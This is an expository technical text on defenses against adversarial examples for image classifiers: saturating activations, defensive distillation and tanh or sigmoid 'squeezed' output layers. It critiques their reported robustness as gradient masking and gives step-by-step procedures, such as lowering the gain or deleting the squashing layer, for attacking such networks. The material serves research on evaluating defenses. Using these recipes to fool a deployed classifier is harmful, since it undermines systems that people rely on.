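Defensive distillation saturates the softmax at the end of the network, but hidden units in earlier layers can saturate too. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum $h$ of its inputs and applies an activation function $\phi$ to it. The sigmoid, $\sigma(h) = 1/(1+e^{-h})$, is steep around $h=0$ and nearly flat where its output approaches 0 or 1. The ReLU, $\max(h, 0)$, is flat below zero and rises linearly above it. In March 2017 Aran Nayebi and Surya Ganguli reported that gradient-based attacks mostly failed against networks trained to keep their hidden units on the flat parts of these functions, and a reply to their work appeared within weeks.

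### Are networks too linear?

The case for saturating activations rests on an explanation of why adversarial examples exist. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are too linear, whereas earlier guesses had blamed their extreme non-linearity. In a linear model, many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the score. Designers choose ReLUs, and tune sigmoid networks to stay on the steep, nearly straight part of the curve, because this makes the networks easy to train.

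Their evidence was that FGSM works well even though it treats the network as linear. With a perturbation budget of 0.25, it raised the MNIST error of a maxout network, which is built from piecewise linear units, to 89.4%. When they moved one digit along the FGSM direction, the logits followed clearly straight lines.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a very non-linear model, a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, in which each unit's output falls off exponentially with the input's distance from a stored template. The same attack, FGSM, gave it an error rate of 55.4%, but its average confidence was only 1.2% on its mistakes, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. They called such networks "naturally immune" because their confidence is low when they are wrong. But a wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker whatever its confidence, and an RBF unit's output is almost flat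 far from its template, so a stronger attack might have done better than FGSM. Every deeper version they tried that was non-linear enough to resist the attack had a high error rate on its own training data.

A network with a hidden layer can be constant around each training image and still give different images different answers, which a linear model cannot do. Its output could look like a staircase, with each image in the middle of a flat step and steep rises between steps. Saturated units are an obvious way to build this shape, but it protects an image only if the step is wider than the perturbation budget, and a perfectly flat step can still be very narrow.

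### The saturation penalty

Nayebi and Ganguli took their inspiration from non-linear computation in the dendrites of biological neurons. They added a penalty to the training loss, of a kind that researchers had already used in auto-encoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input. In its general form it is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \sum_{l} \sum_i \phi_c(h_i^l), \qquad \phi_c(h) = \inf_{h'\,:\,\phi'(h') = 0} |h - h'|.$$

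Here $h_i^l$ is the weighted sum entering unit $i$ of layer $l$, $\phi_c$ is its distance from the nearest flat part of the activation function, and $\lambda$ sets how much saturation counts relative to accuracy. For a ReLU the distance is $\max(h,0)$, which is the unit's output, so the penalty pushes outputs towards zero. A sigmoid is never exactly flat, so $\phi_c$ must be a substitute for the distance, such as the size of the derivative, and the penalty pushes outputs towards 0 or 1.

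They tested fully connected sigmoid and ReLU networks on MNIST, without using adversarial examples in training. Against FGSM, the saturated networks did better than adversarially trained ones. They also tried harder, targeted attacks that lowered the cross-entropy loss for a chosen wrong class over many steps. These usually fooled the ordinary network in fewer than ten steps. For some pairs of classes, such as turning a 3 into a 7, they failed to fool the saturated network even after 30 million steps of Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size. They then ran L-BFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the loss, for 1,000 steps. It fooled the ordinary network for every pair of classes but failed on the saturated one for most pairs, even when it started from the digit the network was least confident about.

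These attacks were targeted, so a saturated softmax would not explain why they failed. Saturated hidden units can block targeted attacks too, because they shrink every $\nabla_x z_i$, whatever label the attacker chooses. Taking more steps doesn't help either. The image kept changing during the 30 million steps, so some gradient entries were not zero, but the gradient may not have pointed in a useful direction.

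Nayebi and Ganguli attributed the robustness to the geometry of the trained networks. At every layer, images of the same class produced nearly identical activations, and images of different classes produced activations much farther apart than in an ordinary network. When they gradually blended one digit into another, the saturated network's probabilities stayed constant over long stretches and then switched abruptly. At the switch, the logits were sensitive to one direction in input space instead of several.

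These observations are compatible with robustness but would also appear without it. Pushing sigmoid outputs from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0 and 1 raises their squared difference from 0.04 to 1, even if the unit still switches at the same input. The blending path is also a poor guide to the nearest boundary, because it only runs from one real digit to another. An attacker looks for the worst direction, where the boundary may be far closer.

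A second part of their account concerns the weights. The saturated networks had heavy-tailed weights, with most near zero and a few very large. Take a linear classifier with two orthogonal class templates, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and use $w_1$ itself as the input. The smallest $\ell_\infty$ change that alters the answer is

$$\epsilon_{\min} = \frac{\|w_1\|_2^2}{\|w_2 - w_1\|_1},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. For a fixed Euclidean length, concentrating the weights in a few entries makes this sum smaller and the required change larger. This is a real mechanism, and it has nothing to do with saturation. In simulations with 20,000 weights, heavy tails raised the required change by almost 40% over normally distributed weights. However, they measured the change relative to the average size of the input's entries. The input was $w_1$, so heavier tails made that average smaller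 as well, which inflates the gain. The pixels of a real digit do not shrink when the weights change.

### Lowering the gain

In *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Brendel and Bethge (April 2017) reported a replication in which they trained three-layer networks on MNIST with the saturation penalty. They checked that the distributions of weights and activations looked like the published ones, then attacked each network twice, once with ordinary FGSM and once with FGSM using a numerically stable gradient. The table gives accuracy.

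| Network | Unaltered digits | Ordinary FGSM | Stable FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary training | 98% | 2.5% | – |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, ordinary training | 98.7% | 0.2% | – |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

FGSM had little effect on the saturated sigmoid network because more than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero. The rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in the ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged. It succeeded on 62% of the remaining 2.1%, or about 1.3% of all images. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, so the network had probably already misclassified some of those images.

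In 32-bit arithmetic, the gradient through a saturated sigmoid can become exactly zero. At $h = 40$, the sigmoid's derivative $\sigma(h)(1-\sigma(h))$ is about $4 \times 10^{-18}$, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds $\sigma(40)$ to exactly 1, so the computed derivative is 0. At $h = -40$, 32-bit arithmetic can still represent the derivative. But the chain rule multiplies one such factor for each layer, and the product of three is about $10^{-52}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 0.

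Brendel and Bethge's attack changes the gain, a number $g$ that multiplies $h$ inside the sigmoid:

1. Make a copy of the saturated network with the same weights, and replace every $\sigma(h)$ by $\sigma(gh)$ with $g$ well below 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels on this copy. With $g = 0.1$, the unit above has an input of 4 instead of 40, and its sigmoid has a slope of about 0.018 instead of 0.
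3. Take the sign of that gradient and change every pixel by the full budget, as in ordinary FGSM.
4. Show the altered image to the original network, where the gain is 1, and count a success only if that network gets it wrong.

Lowering the gain of hidden units, unlike dividing the logits by a temperature, can change the predicted class because it changes the next layer's inputs. A copy of the network with lowered gain therefore works more like a substitute model that the attacker doesn't have to train.

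The copy is a very good substitute because every first-layer unit switches at the same place in both networks. The sigmoid crosses one half where $h=0$, and multiplying $h$ by $g$ does not move that point. The switching points of deeper units can shift somewhat, but those units have the same weights and respond to the same features. The copy's gradient therefore shows which pixel changes push units towards their switching points, and in the original network a unit that crosses this point goes almost all the way from 1 to 0.

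Brendel and Bethge's measurements suggest a more drastic reduction in gain than the modest one they describe, which would leave the activations close to 0 and 1. FGSM was highly successful with gains below $10^{-3}$ and became weaker above that, as exact zeros appeared in the gradient. At a gain of $10^{-3}$, a unit stays near 0 or 1 only if its original input was in the thousands. If the inputs were smaller, the reduced-gain copy was almost linear, and images made with it still fooled the saturated network.

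The ReLU network needed a different fix because its softmax was saturated. Brendel and Bethge scaled down the final layer's activations before computing the gradient, much like dividing a distilled network's logits by its temperature. A ReLU is flat on only one side, and a network with every unit on that side would produce the same output for every image. Some units therefore have to stay active, and the gradient can pass through them. This makes the ReLU result evidence about the softmax more than about saturation in the hidden layers.

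Brendel and Bethge did not have the original source code and could not rule out unintended differences in implementation or settings, so they could not be certain that the attack would break Nayebi and Ganguli's own networks. They concluded that nobody had yet shown the reported robustness to be more than a numerical limitation. They also didn't repeat the L-BFGS and 30-million-step attacks, but this matters less because a single stable gradient step reduced the replicated sigmoid network's accuracy to 1.7%.

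Nayebi and Ganguli do not seem to have published an answer. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) cites their network as an example of gradient masking. It also introduces the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label, so zero gradients do not stop it. It applies that attack to distilled networks, but not to networks with saturated hidden units.

### Saturation with bounded weights

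Large weights are the easiest way for a network to satisfy the penalty, and they don't make it harder to fool. For a first-layer unit with $h = w \cdot x + b$, the smallest $\ell_\infty$ change that brings it to its switching point is

$$\frac{|h|}{\|w\|_1}.$$

Multiplying the weights and the bias $b$ by 10 can raise $h$ from 4 to 40, where the computed derivative is zero, but it doesn't change this distance. The same was true of multiplying the logits by 100 in the toy model.

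*And/or trade-off in artificial neurons* (Fontana, 2021) makes essentially this diagnosis and tries to fix the scheme. Before every training batch, the method rescales each unit's positive weights to add up to 1 and limits the negative weights to the same total magnitude. The unit's input $h$ then stays between −1 and 1, and its activation is $\sigma(8h)$. An extra training term rewards saturation, measured for a unit with output $y$ as the average of $\tanh(2\,|y - 0.5|)$. Because the weights are limited, a unit can saturate only if its input moves further from the switching point relative to the size of those weights.

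This design also keeps the hidden gradient alive. The derivative of $\sigma(8h)$ cannot fall below about 0.0027 when $h$ lies between −1 and 1, and a product of a few such factors is nowhere near the limits of 32-bit arithmetic. Fontana reports these accuracies on MNIST:

| Budget ($\ell_\infty$) | Ordinary training, FGSM | Fontana's method, FGSM | Fontana's method, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.4% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
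| 0.1 | 29.4% | 89.1% | 88.2% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 81.3% | 77.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 71.4% | 56.9% |

PGD lowers accuracy more than FGSM here, and accuracy keeps falling as the perturbation budget grows. Both attacks would have had almost no effect on a network with zero gradients, so this looks more like real robustness than the 2017 result. However, the evidence comes from a small, single-author preprint that doesn't test gradient-free attacks or a larger dataset. It is also unclear whether saturation is responsible for the robustness. Bounding the weights already limits how far a perturbation can move each unit, and the method also filters the inputs and adds a second training term. Fontana doesn't test these components separately.

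*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports ImageNet results for bounded activations without a saturation penalty. The networks were versions of the Inception v3 image classifier, trained on one-step targeted adversarial examples. They used either the ReLU, the hyperbolic tangent, the ReLU6, which levels off at 6, or a "ReluDecay" function, $\max(h,0)/(1+\beta\max(h,0)^2)$, which rises and then falls back towards zero. The table gives accuracy under whichever of two iterative attacks, one targeted and one untargeted, reduced accuracy more, with attack budgets in brightness levels out of 255.

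| Activation | Unaltered | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 77.5% | 28.4% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| ReLU6 | 77.7% | 31.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| ReluDecay, $\beta = 0.1$ | 75.3% | 26.7% | 20.6% | 6.5% | 2.4% |
| tanh | 74.5% | 24.5% | 6.6% | 2.7% | 0.9% |

The hyperbolic tangent, which saturates on both sides, did worse than the ReLU at every budget. ReluDecay helped noticeably at a budget of 4, but at a budget of 8 no activation kept accuracy above 7%. The paper recommends such functions as an additional defence against iterative attacks, which seems more favourable than these results justify.

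### Testing the linearity premise

The replicated sigmoid network has flat regions and sudden jumps, which make it about as non-linear as a network can be, yet one gradient step computed on a softened copy fools it. Strong non-linearity in the hidden units is therefore not enough for robustness. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) directly tested the separate question of whether linearity causes adversarial examples in ordinary networks.

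A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one. Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote an algorithm that finds every region boundary along a straight line, and ran it on lines from MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to FGSM versions that the network misclassified. These lines crossed many regions, so the network was not linear along them. They typically crossed more regions than lines of the same length in random directions.

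Crossing many regions would not matter if the slope were nearly the same in all of them. They also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line to its adversarial example, and the average difference was more than 250%. They conclude that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. The result does rule out the claim that the network is close to linear between the two images. But FGSM only needs the signs of the gradient to be right often enough, and on these lines they were. Many small pixel changes can add up to a large change in the output even when the network is far from linear.

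The comparison between training methods is harder to reconcile with the premise, because the robust networks were more linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur trained networks for robustness with either PGD examples or DiffAI, a method based on provable bounds, and these networks had up to five times fewer regions along the same distance. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer regions cause robustness, result from it, or share a cause with it.

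In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and Gowal (2019) added a training penalty for any departure of the loss from a straight line near the training images. On ImageNet, their network kept 47% accuracy under a strong untargeted white-box attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, which they report as better than the previous best. If linearity were the problem, the penalty should have made the network easier to fool. They associate highly non-linear loss surfaces with models that stop weak attacks but fail against stronger ones.

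Robustness depends on how steep the score is relative to the gap to the next class. A linear score can be robust if it is too shallow for any allowed perturbation to close that gap. A saturation penalty that the network can satisfy by enlarging its weights does not change the ratio of steepness to gap.

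## Sigmoid or tanh at the output layer as a block on targeted attacks

A saturated softmax leaves an untargeted attack on the cross-entropy loss without a gradient, but a targeted attack still has one. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, argued from this difference that no defense can block white-box targeted attacks without also destroying the network's ability to learn. However, Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, presented networks that had learned normally and on which targeted attacks almost always failed. Their method puts a sigmoid or a hyperbolic tangent (tanh) between the logits and the softmax.

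### The argument that blocking prevents learning

Katzir and Elovici start from defensive distillation and reason as follows:

1. Training at a high temperature enlarges the logits. At a test temperature of 1, the network therefore gives the true class a probability $p_y$ close to 1.
2. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true class. The derivative of that loss with respect to the true class's logit is $p_y - 1$, which goes to 0.
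3. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a target class $t$. The derivative with respect to the target's logit is $p_t - 1$. Since $p_t$ is close to 0, this goes to −1.
4. The targeted loss treats the target label as if it were correct. The order of the classes is arbitrary, so an attacker computes the same loss as someone who shuffles the labels and retrains the network.
5. Training starts from random weights and needs large gradients wherever the network is wrong. A defence that removes the targeted gradient removes the gradient that training needs.

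They call the result "an impossible tradeoff". The journal version, Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Gradients Cannot Be Tamed*, makes the same claim.

They reduced MNIST to two randomly chosen digits so that they could plot each test image using its two logits as coordinates. They trained a small convolutional network normally and again with defensive distillation at a training temperature of 30. FGSM pushed most images across the line of equal logits on the ordinary network, but not on the distilled one. BIM and the saliency attack also failed on the distilled network, but the targeted versions of FGSM and BIM succeeded, as did Carlini and Wagner's attack. This surprised them because, with only two classes, aiming for any wrong class is the same as aiming for the other class.

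The distilled network's logits were about 15 times as large as the ordinary network's, half the factor needed to compensate fully for a temperature of 30. Katzir and Elovici also trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at a high temperature without a teacher, then lowered the temperature. These networks were as accurate and as resistant to attack as fully distilled ones, which fits the earlier evidence that the resistance comes from the enlarged logits rather than the soft labels.

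The plots don't show success rates, but Tuna and colleagues later measured some on ten-class data. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 3/255, distillation cut the success rate of untargeted BIM from 93.53% to 15.01%, counting only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack. The success rate of targeted BIM barely changed, from 57.36% without distillation to 57.22% with it.

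### Targeted goals and targeted losses

The two limits in steps 2 and 3 are correct, but Katzir and Elovici overstate how much distillation changes the second. They describe the targeted gradient as several orders of magnitude larger than in an ordinary network. With two classes and an ordinary logit gap of 5, $p_t - 1$ is already −0.993, and distillation only takes it to −1. The gradient at the pixels does grow because the logits become steeper, but only by about the same factor as the logits. This growth doesn't affect attacks that use only the sign of the gradient.

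The two-class case also shows why "targeted" is the wrong label for what gets through. With two classes, the direction in which each attack moves the image is

$$\text{untargeted: } p_t\,\nabla_x(z_t - z_y), \qquad \text{targeted: } (1 - p_t)\,\nabla_x(z_t - z_y).$$

Both forms give the same direction, so FGSM would make the same change to the image with either one if the computer could store $p_t$. The untargeted form fails only because $p_t$ rounds to zero, whereas $1 - p_t$ rounds to one. In their analysis of rounding errors, Yu and colleagues treat targeted and untargeted attacks separately, and also separate the stages before and after an attack succeeds. This second distinction matters because the multipliers change once the image has crossed the boundary.

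An untargeted attacker can therefore choose a better loss. The untargeted attack DeepFool is a clear counterexample to Katzir and Elovici's claim that distillation gives complete protection against such attacks. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats. Tuna and colleagues found that it fooled the distilled CIFAR-10 network on 99.76% of images, against 99.98% for the ordinary one. Carlini and Wagner had reported that DeepFool fails on distilled networks because the gradient of the softmax output is almost always zero. The results probably differ because Carlini and Wagner ran DeepFool on the softmax output, while Tuna and colleagues ran it on the values before the softmax.

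An attacker can also turn a targeted attack into an untargeted one by aiming it at each wrong class in turn and keeping any attempt that succeeds, so a defence that fails against targeted attacks also fails against untargeted ones. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which broke a series of published defences, uses this conversion as a routine step.

The saliency attack is targeted but fails on distilled networks, so Katzir and Elovici treat it as an exception. The attack searches for one pixel that lowers the true class and another that raises the target, and they attribute its failure to the first search, which uses an untargeted gradient. On softmax outputs, however, the gradient for the second search also vanishes, because the target's probability has rounded to zero. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) tested several variants of the attack on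 networks distilled at a temperature of 100. Every variant based on the softmax output failed, and every variant based on the logits succeeded. Carlini and Wagner had found that the logit version failed too, so the evidence on it conflicts. The saliency attack is no longer an exception if attacks are grouped by which output they differentiate instead of by whether they have a target.

### Gradients during training and after it

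The step from attacks to learning is weaker. Training follows the gradient with respect to the weights $\theta$, and an attacker follows the gradient with respect to the pixels $x$:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,\nabla_\theta z_i, \qquad \nabla_x L = \sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,\nabla_x z_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the label in use and 0 for the others. The two share the multiplier $p_i - y_i$ but not the second factor. Suppose a classifier rounds every pixel to a few brightness levels before its first layer. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient at the pixels is zero for every label, yet the weights behind the rounding step receive their full gradients and train normally.

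Timing matters even more, because training needs gradients while the weights are still changing, but the attacker encounters the network only after training. The owner can alter the network in between. It might then be impossible to retrain the network on shuffled labels, but nobody needs to do that with a deployed classifier. Nayebi and Ganguli's earlier saturated networks learned normally, yet targeted attacks on them mostly failed.

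Katzir and Elovici partly concede this in their conclusion, where they suggest that researchers try to stop a finished network from learning anything more while keeping it as accurate as before. If that can be done, the tradeoff is not impossible.

A defence can block an attack without removing its gradient, because even an attacker with a perfect gradient fails if the decision boundary lies outside the perturbation budget. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, ran a strong targeted attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy fell to 0.0% for a network with ordinary training, but the same architecture with adversarial training kept 46.1%. Adversarial training therefore blocked the attack on many images without preventing the network from learning. *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything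 Everywhere” Defense* (2024) singles out adversarial training as the exception among empirical defences, the rest of which attackers have broken.

Only a narrow result about the softmax holds up. Saturating the softmax cannot hide the gradient of the targeted loss. Tuna and colleagues explain that $p_t - 1$ is close to zero only if the network already gives the target class a probability close to 1, which it does not do on a correctly classified image. Making the targeted gradient vanish therefore requires a zero elsewhere in the gradient computation.

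### Squeezed models

Tuna and colleagues add a tanh or sigmoid layer after the logits and call the resulting networks squeezed models. During training, each logit $z_k$ passes through $\tanh(z_k/T)$ or $\sigma(z_k/T)$ before it reaches the softmax, with $T = 20$ for MNIST and $T = 50$ for CIFAR-10. As in defensive distillation, they drop the temperature at test time, so the network computes $\tanh(z_k)$ or $\sigma(z_k)$, but they train only one network.

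The chain rule now has one more factor. For the tanh version at test time, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,(1 - \tanh^2 z_k)\,\nabla_x z_k.$$

In the sigmoid version, $\sigma(z_k)(1-\sigma(z_k))$ replaces $1 - \tanh^2 z_k$. Tuna and colleagues write the product for a single class, but the full gradient is a sum over all classes, so it vanishes only if every class is on a flat part of the curve. Training encourages this by pushing the true class's logit far above zero and all the others far below. Since the new factor does not depend on the label, it suppresses both targeted and untargeted gradients.

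A logit of 15 shows how strong the effect is. With a training temperature of 20, the tanh receives $15/20 = 0.75$ during training, and its derivative with respect to the logit is $(1-\tanh^2 0.75)/20$, or about 0.03. That is small but perfectly usable. At test time the tanh receives 15, and the factor becomes

$$1 - \tanh^2 15 \approx 4e^{-30} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{-13}.$$

In 32-bit arithmetic, $\tanh$ rounds to exactly 1 from a logit of about 9, so at a logit of 15, software that computes the derivative of $\tanh$ as one minus the square of the output gets exactly 0. The network thus has a gradient while it learns and none afterwards, a possibility that Katzir and Elovici overlook in their argument.

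The sigmoid needs larger logits than tanh before its gradient vanishes. At a logit of 15, its derivative is about $3 \times 10^{-7}$, which is still enough for sign-based attacks. At about 17, the output rounds to 1 and the computed derivative becomes zero, but for negative logits the derivative stays nonzero until roughly −100. The reported results suggest that the trained logits usually reach these values, though Tuna and colleagues do not report their size.

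There is a good reason to expect very large logits. The tanh limits the softmax's inputs to the range from −1 to 1, so with ten classes the highest probability the network can give is

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + 9e^{-1}} \approx 0.451,$$

and with the sigmoid, whose outputs run from 0 to 1, it is $e/(e+9) \approx 0.232$. Tuna and colleagues report 0.450 and 0.232, so their figures are right apart from rounding. They also give 0.061 and 0.085 as the lowest probabilities, which match $1/(e^2+9)$ and $1/(e+9)$. These are the scores of the nine wrong classes when exactly one class is fully on.

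The softmax in a squeezed model is therefore far from saturation. For the true class, $p_y - 1$ never gets closer to zero than −0.55 with the tanh or −0.77 with the sigmoid. In an ordinary network, the logits gradually stop growing as predictions become confident. Here the loss gradient at the softmax input stays large, and only the flattening of the tanh or sigmoid slows the growth. Kanai and colleagues had proved the limiting case two years earlier. If a network can produce any logits for each training image, the loss with a tanh or sigmoid before the softmax is lowest when those logits are infinite.

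### The reported success rates

Tuna and colleagues compared four versions of the same convolutional network on each dataset. On unaltered MNIST digits, the ordinary version was 99.35% accurate, the distilled 99.41%, the sigmoid 98.97% and the tanh 99.16%. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 83.95%, 84.68%, 82.37% and 80.15% in the same order, so the tanh version scored almost four points lower than the ordinary one.

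They attacked only images that the network had first classified correctly. The targeted attacks aimed at the digit 2 on MNIST and at cars on CIFAR-10, and BIM took 20 steps of a tenth of the budget each. Each cell below gives the attack success rate in per cent at the smaller budget and then at double that budget. For CIFAR-10 the $\ell_\infty$ budgets are 3/255 and 6/255:

| Attack (CIFAR-10) | Ordinary | Distilled | Sigmoid | Tanh |
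|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.38 → 80.58 | 13.88 → 13.85 | 4.07 → 4.04 | 1.64 → 1.70 |
| Targeted FGSM | 22.84 → 25.41 | 21.36 → 25.58 | 0.56 → 0.64 | 0.23 → 0.30 |
| BIM | 93.53 → 96.75 | 15.01 → 15.11 | 2.61 → 3.07 | 0.95 → 1.14 |
| Targeted BIM | 57.36 → 68.16 | 57.22 → 73.07 | 0.46 → 0.60 | 0.22 → 0.29 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 2.93 → 3.08 | 1.36 → 1.75 |
| DeepFool | 99.98 → 99.98 | 99.76 → 100 | 2.22 → 2.17 | 0.87 → 0.89 |

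For MNIST the budgets are 0.1 and 0.2:

| Attack (MNIST) | Ordinary | Distilled | Sigmoid | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 9.75 → 31.09 | 2.13 → 2.23 | 0.12 → 0.38 | 0.38 → 0.12 |
| Targeted FGSM | 1.77 → 9.86 | 1.74 → 8.33 | 0.04 → 0.03 | 0.03 → 0.04 |
| BIM | 34.20 → 98.19 | 2.31 → 2.71 | 0.05 → 0.23 | 0.19 → 0.08 |
| Targeted BIM | 13.04 → 90.05 | 9.31 → 77.77 | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.02 → 0.04 |
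| Carlini–Wagner | 80.94 → 100 | 59.99 → 99.96 | 0.04 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.11 |
| DeepFool | 29.73 → 97.69 | 21.22 → 87.41 | 0.06 → 0.17 | 0.14 → 0.06 |

The Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks instead had $\ell_2$ budgets of 1.35 and 2.70 on MNIST and 0.798 and 1.596 on CIFAR-10. Tuna and colleagues' formula for converting the $\ell_\infty$ budgets to $\ell_2$ reproduces the MNIST values, but it gives only 0.32 and 0.63 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values. The attacks on CIFAR-10 therefore had about two and a half times the intended budget, which makes their failure on the squeezed models more striking.

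### What doubling the budget should do

Every perturbation allowed at 3/255 is also allowed at 6/255, so a larger budget cannot hurt an attacker who searches well. On the ordinary MNIST network, doubling the budget raised BIM's success rate from 34% to 98%. On the squeezed models, it made almost no difference. FGSM's success rate went from 4.07% to 4.04% on the sigmoid network for CIFAR-10 and from 0.38% to 0.12% on the tanh network for MNIST.

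The MNIST fall may be a clerical error. FGSM's success on the sigmoid network rose from 0.12% to 0.38%, the same two numbers in reverse, and the BIM and DeepFool results cross in a similar way. If somebody swapped the two squeezed columns in one of the tables, doubling the budget didn't change FGSM's success on either network. That would be no more reassuring, because if the boundary were merely farther away, doubling the budget should have brought some images near it within reach.

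The distilled network is a useful comparison because the cause of its resistance is known. On CIFAR-10, FGSM and BIM fool it 14% to 15% of the time at both budgets, while DeepFool fools it almost every time. A plausible explanation for such a plateau is that the attack succeeds on the few images whose gradients do not round to zero and fails on the rest, whatever the budget. The squeezed models show the same plateau at a lower success rate for every attack.

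At the smaller budget, FGSM also beat BIM on both squeezed CIFAR-10 networks, by 4.07% to 2.61% and 1.64% to 0.95%. BIM uses 20 gradients to FGSM's one and did much better on the ordinary network, so it should do worse here only if the gradients are bad.

The Carlini–Wagner attack may also have failed because of vanishing gradients, even though it succeeded on every image with the distilled CIFAR-10 network. The attack gets past a saturated softmax by using the difference between logits. But Tuna and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole network and still uses it "as it is", and they ran the attacks with Foolbox, a software library that works on whatever outputs the model returns. Unless they removed the new layer first, the attack compared $\tanh z_t$ with $\tanh z_y$ instead of $z_t$ with $z_y$, so its gradient contained the same vanishing factor as that of the cross-entropy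 loss.

DeepFool has the same problem, because it uses the gradients of the outputs to estimate where the decision boundary is. Tuna and colleagues argue that it fails because it relies on networks being nearly linear, and the output activation adds extra non-linearity. But a white-box attacker can read the values before that activation, where the network is as linear as any other.

### Removing the squashing function

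Like any strictly increasing function applied to every logit, the tanh and the sigmoid change no prediction in exact arithmetic, with or without the temperature. An attacker can therefore work on a copy of the network:

1. Copy the squeezed model and delete the tanh or sigmoid after the logits.
2. Check that the copy and the original give the same answers on unaltered images.
3. Run an attack on the difference between the copy's logits, so that no softmax can saturate.
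4. Show the altered images to the original network and count only those it gets wrong.

Another option is to keep the tanh but restore the training temperature inside it. The logit of 15 would again give the tanh an input of 0.75, where the curve is steep. Logits that training has pushed much higher would need a larger temperature.

The linear toy model, with a logit gap of 5 and a boundary at an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.064, shows how this should work. Suppose the two logits are 2.5 and −2.5, and training at $T = 20$ makes them and their weights 20 times as large. At test time the tanh receives 50 and −50, and every attack that differentiates its output gets a gradient of exactly zero. But the boundary is still at 0.064. On a copy of the network without the tanh, FGSM with a budget of 0.1 and the logit difference as its loss changes the gap from 100 to about −57. The logits are now about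 −28 and 28, so the original network outputs −1 and 1, which is the wrong answer.

Ties caused by rounding complicate this slightly. The software usually breaks a tie by picking the class that comes first in the list, so if an attack lifts the target's logit above the true class's but leaves both above 9, the original network may still give the right answer. Ties also weaken the defence, because if every logit falls below −9, all ten classes tie and the network picks the first class whatever the image shows.

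An attacker can break ties by continuing until the true class's logit is well below zero and the target's is well above it. This may take a somewhat larger perturbation, so ties could add a little real robustness for classes early in the list. Tuna and colleagues recommend high-precision arithmetic to avoid rounding errors, which would make ties rarer but also restore some of the gradient. In 64-bit arithmetic, the tanh rounds to 1 only when the logit reaches about 19, and a sign-based attack can use a factor of $10^{-13}$ as readily as a factor of 1. The attack would still work poorly, because the class whose logit is nearest to zero would dominate the sum.

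### Missing tests and similar defences

Tuna and colleagues did not report an attack on the values before the squashing function, or any black-box attack. They describe Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's outputs but no gradients, as able to break defences that rely on gradient masking, and they mention HopSkipJump, which needs only the predicted label, but they ran neither. HopSkipJump would be more informative here because the outputs are almost always −1 or 1. Small random changes leave such outputs exactly the same, so Square Attack, which compares outputs, would have nothing to guide it.

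A transfer test would have taken little extra work, since the researchers already had an ordinary network with the same architecture and training data. BIM fooled that network on 98.19% of MNIST digits at a perturbation budget of 0.2, and the researchers could have tested the squeezed models on the same altered digits.

They also stopped at modest budgets. A check at larger budgets would have helped. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) includes one, although it studies a penalty on large logits rather than squeezed models. On one of its CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy under PGD fell from 14.48% at a budget of 50 brightness levels to 0.00% at 255. If an attack still failed on a squeezed model at such budgets, the attack itself would have to be broken.

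Verma and Swami (2019) proposed a closely related defence that gave each class a binary code, trained a set of networks to predict one bit each, and chose the class whose code best matched the outputs. They reported about 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031. Their results gave reason to doubt this figure before anyone attacked the defence properly, because they also showed nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image into uniform grey. No classifier can do better than chance on identical grey images, so *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* cited the 40% figure as a sign of gradient masking.

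The cause was a numerically unstable sequence in the code, which passed each network's output through a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm. Removing the sigmoid and the first logarithm and attacking with the logit difference reduced accuracy to below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes, restarting five times and keeping any success along the way reduced it to below 5%. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) gives the same diagnosis and names tanh, log and softmax as the unstable operations. This is the closest thing to a test of squeezed models, because both defences apply a squashing function to the outputs.

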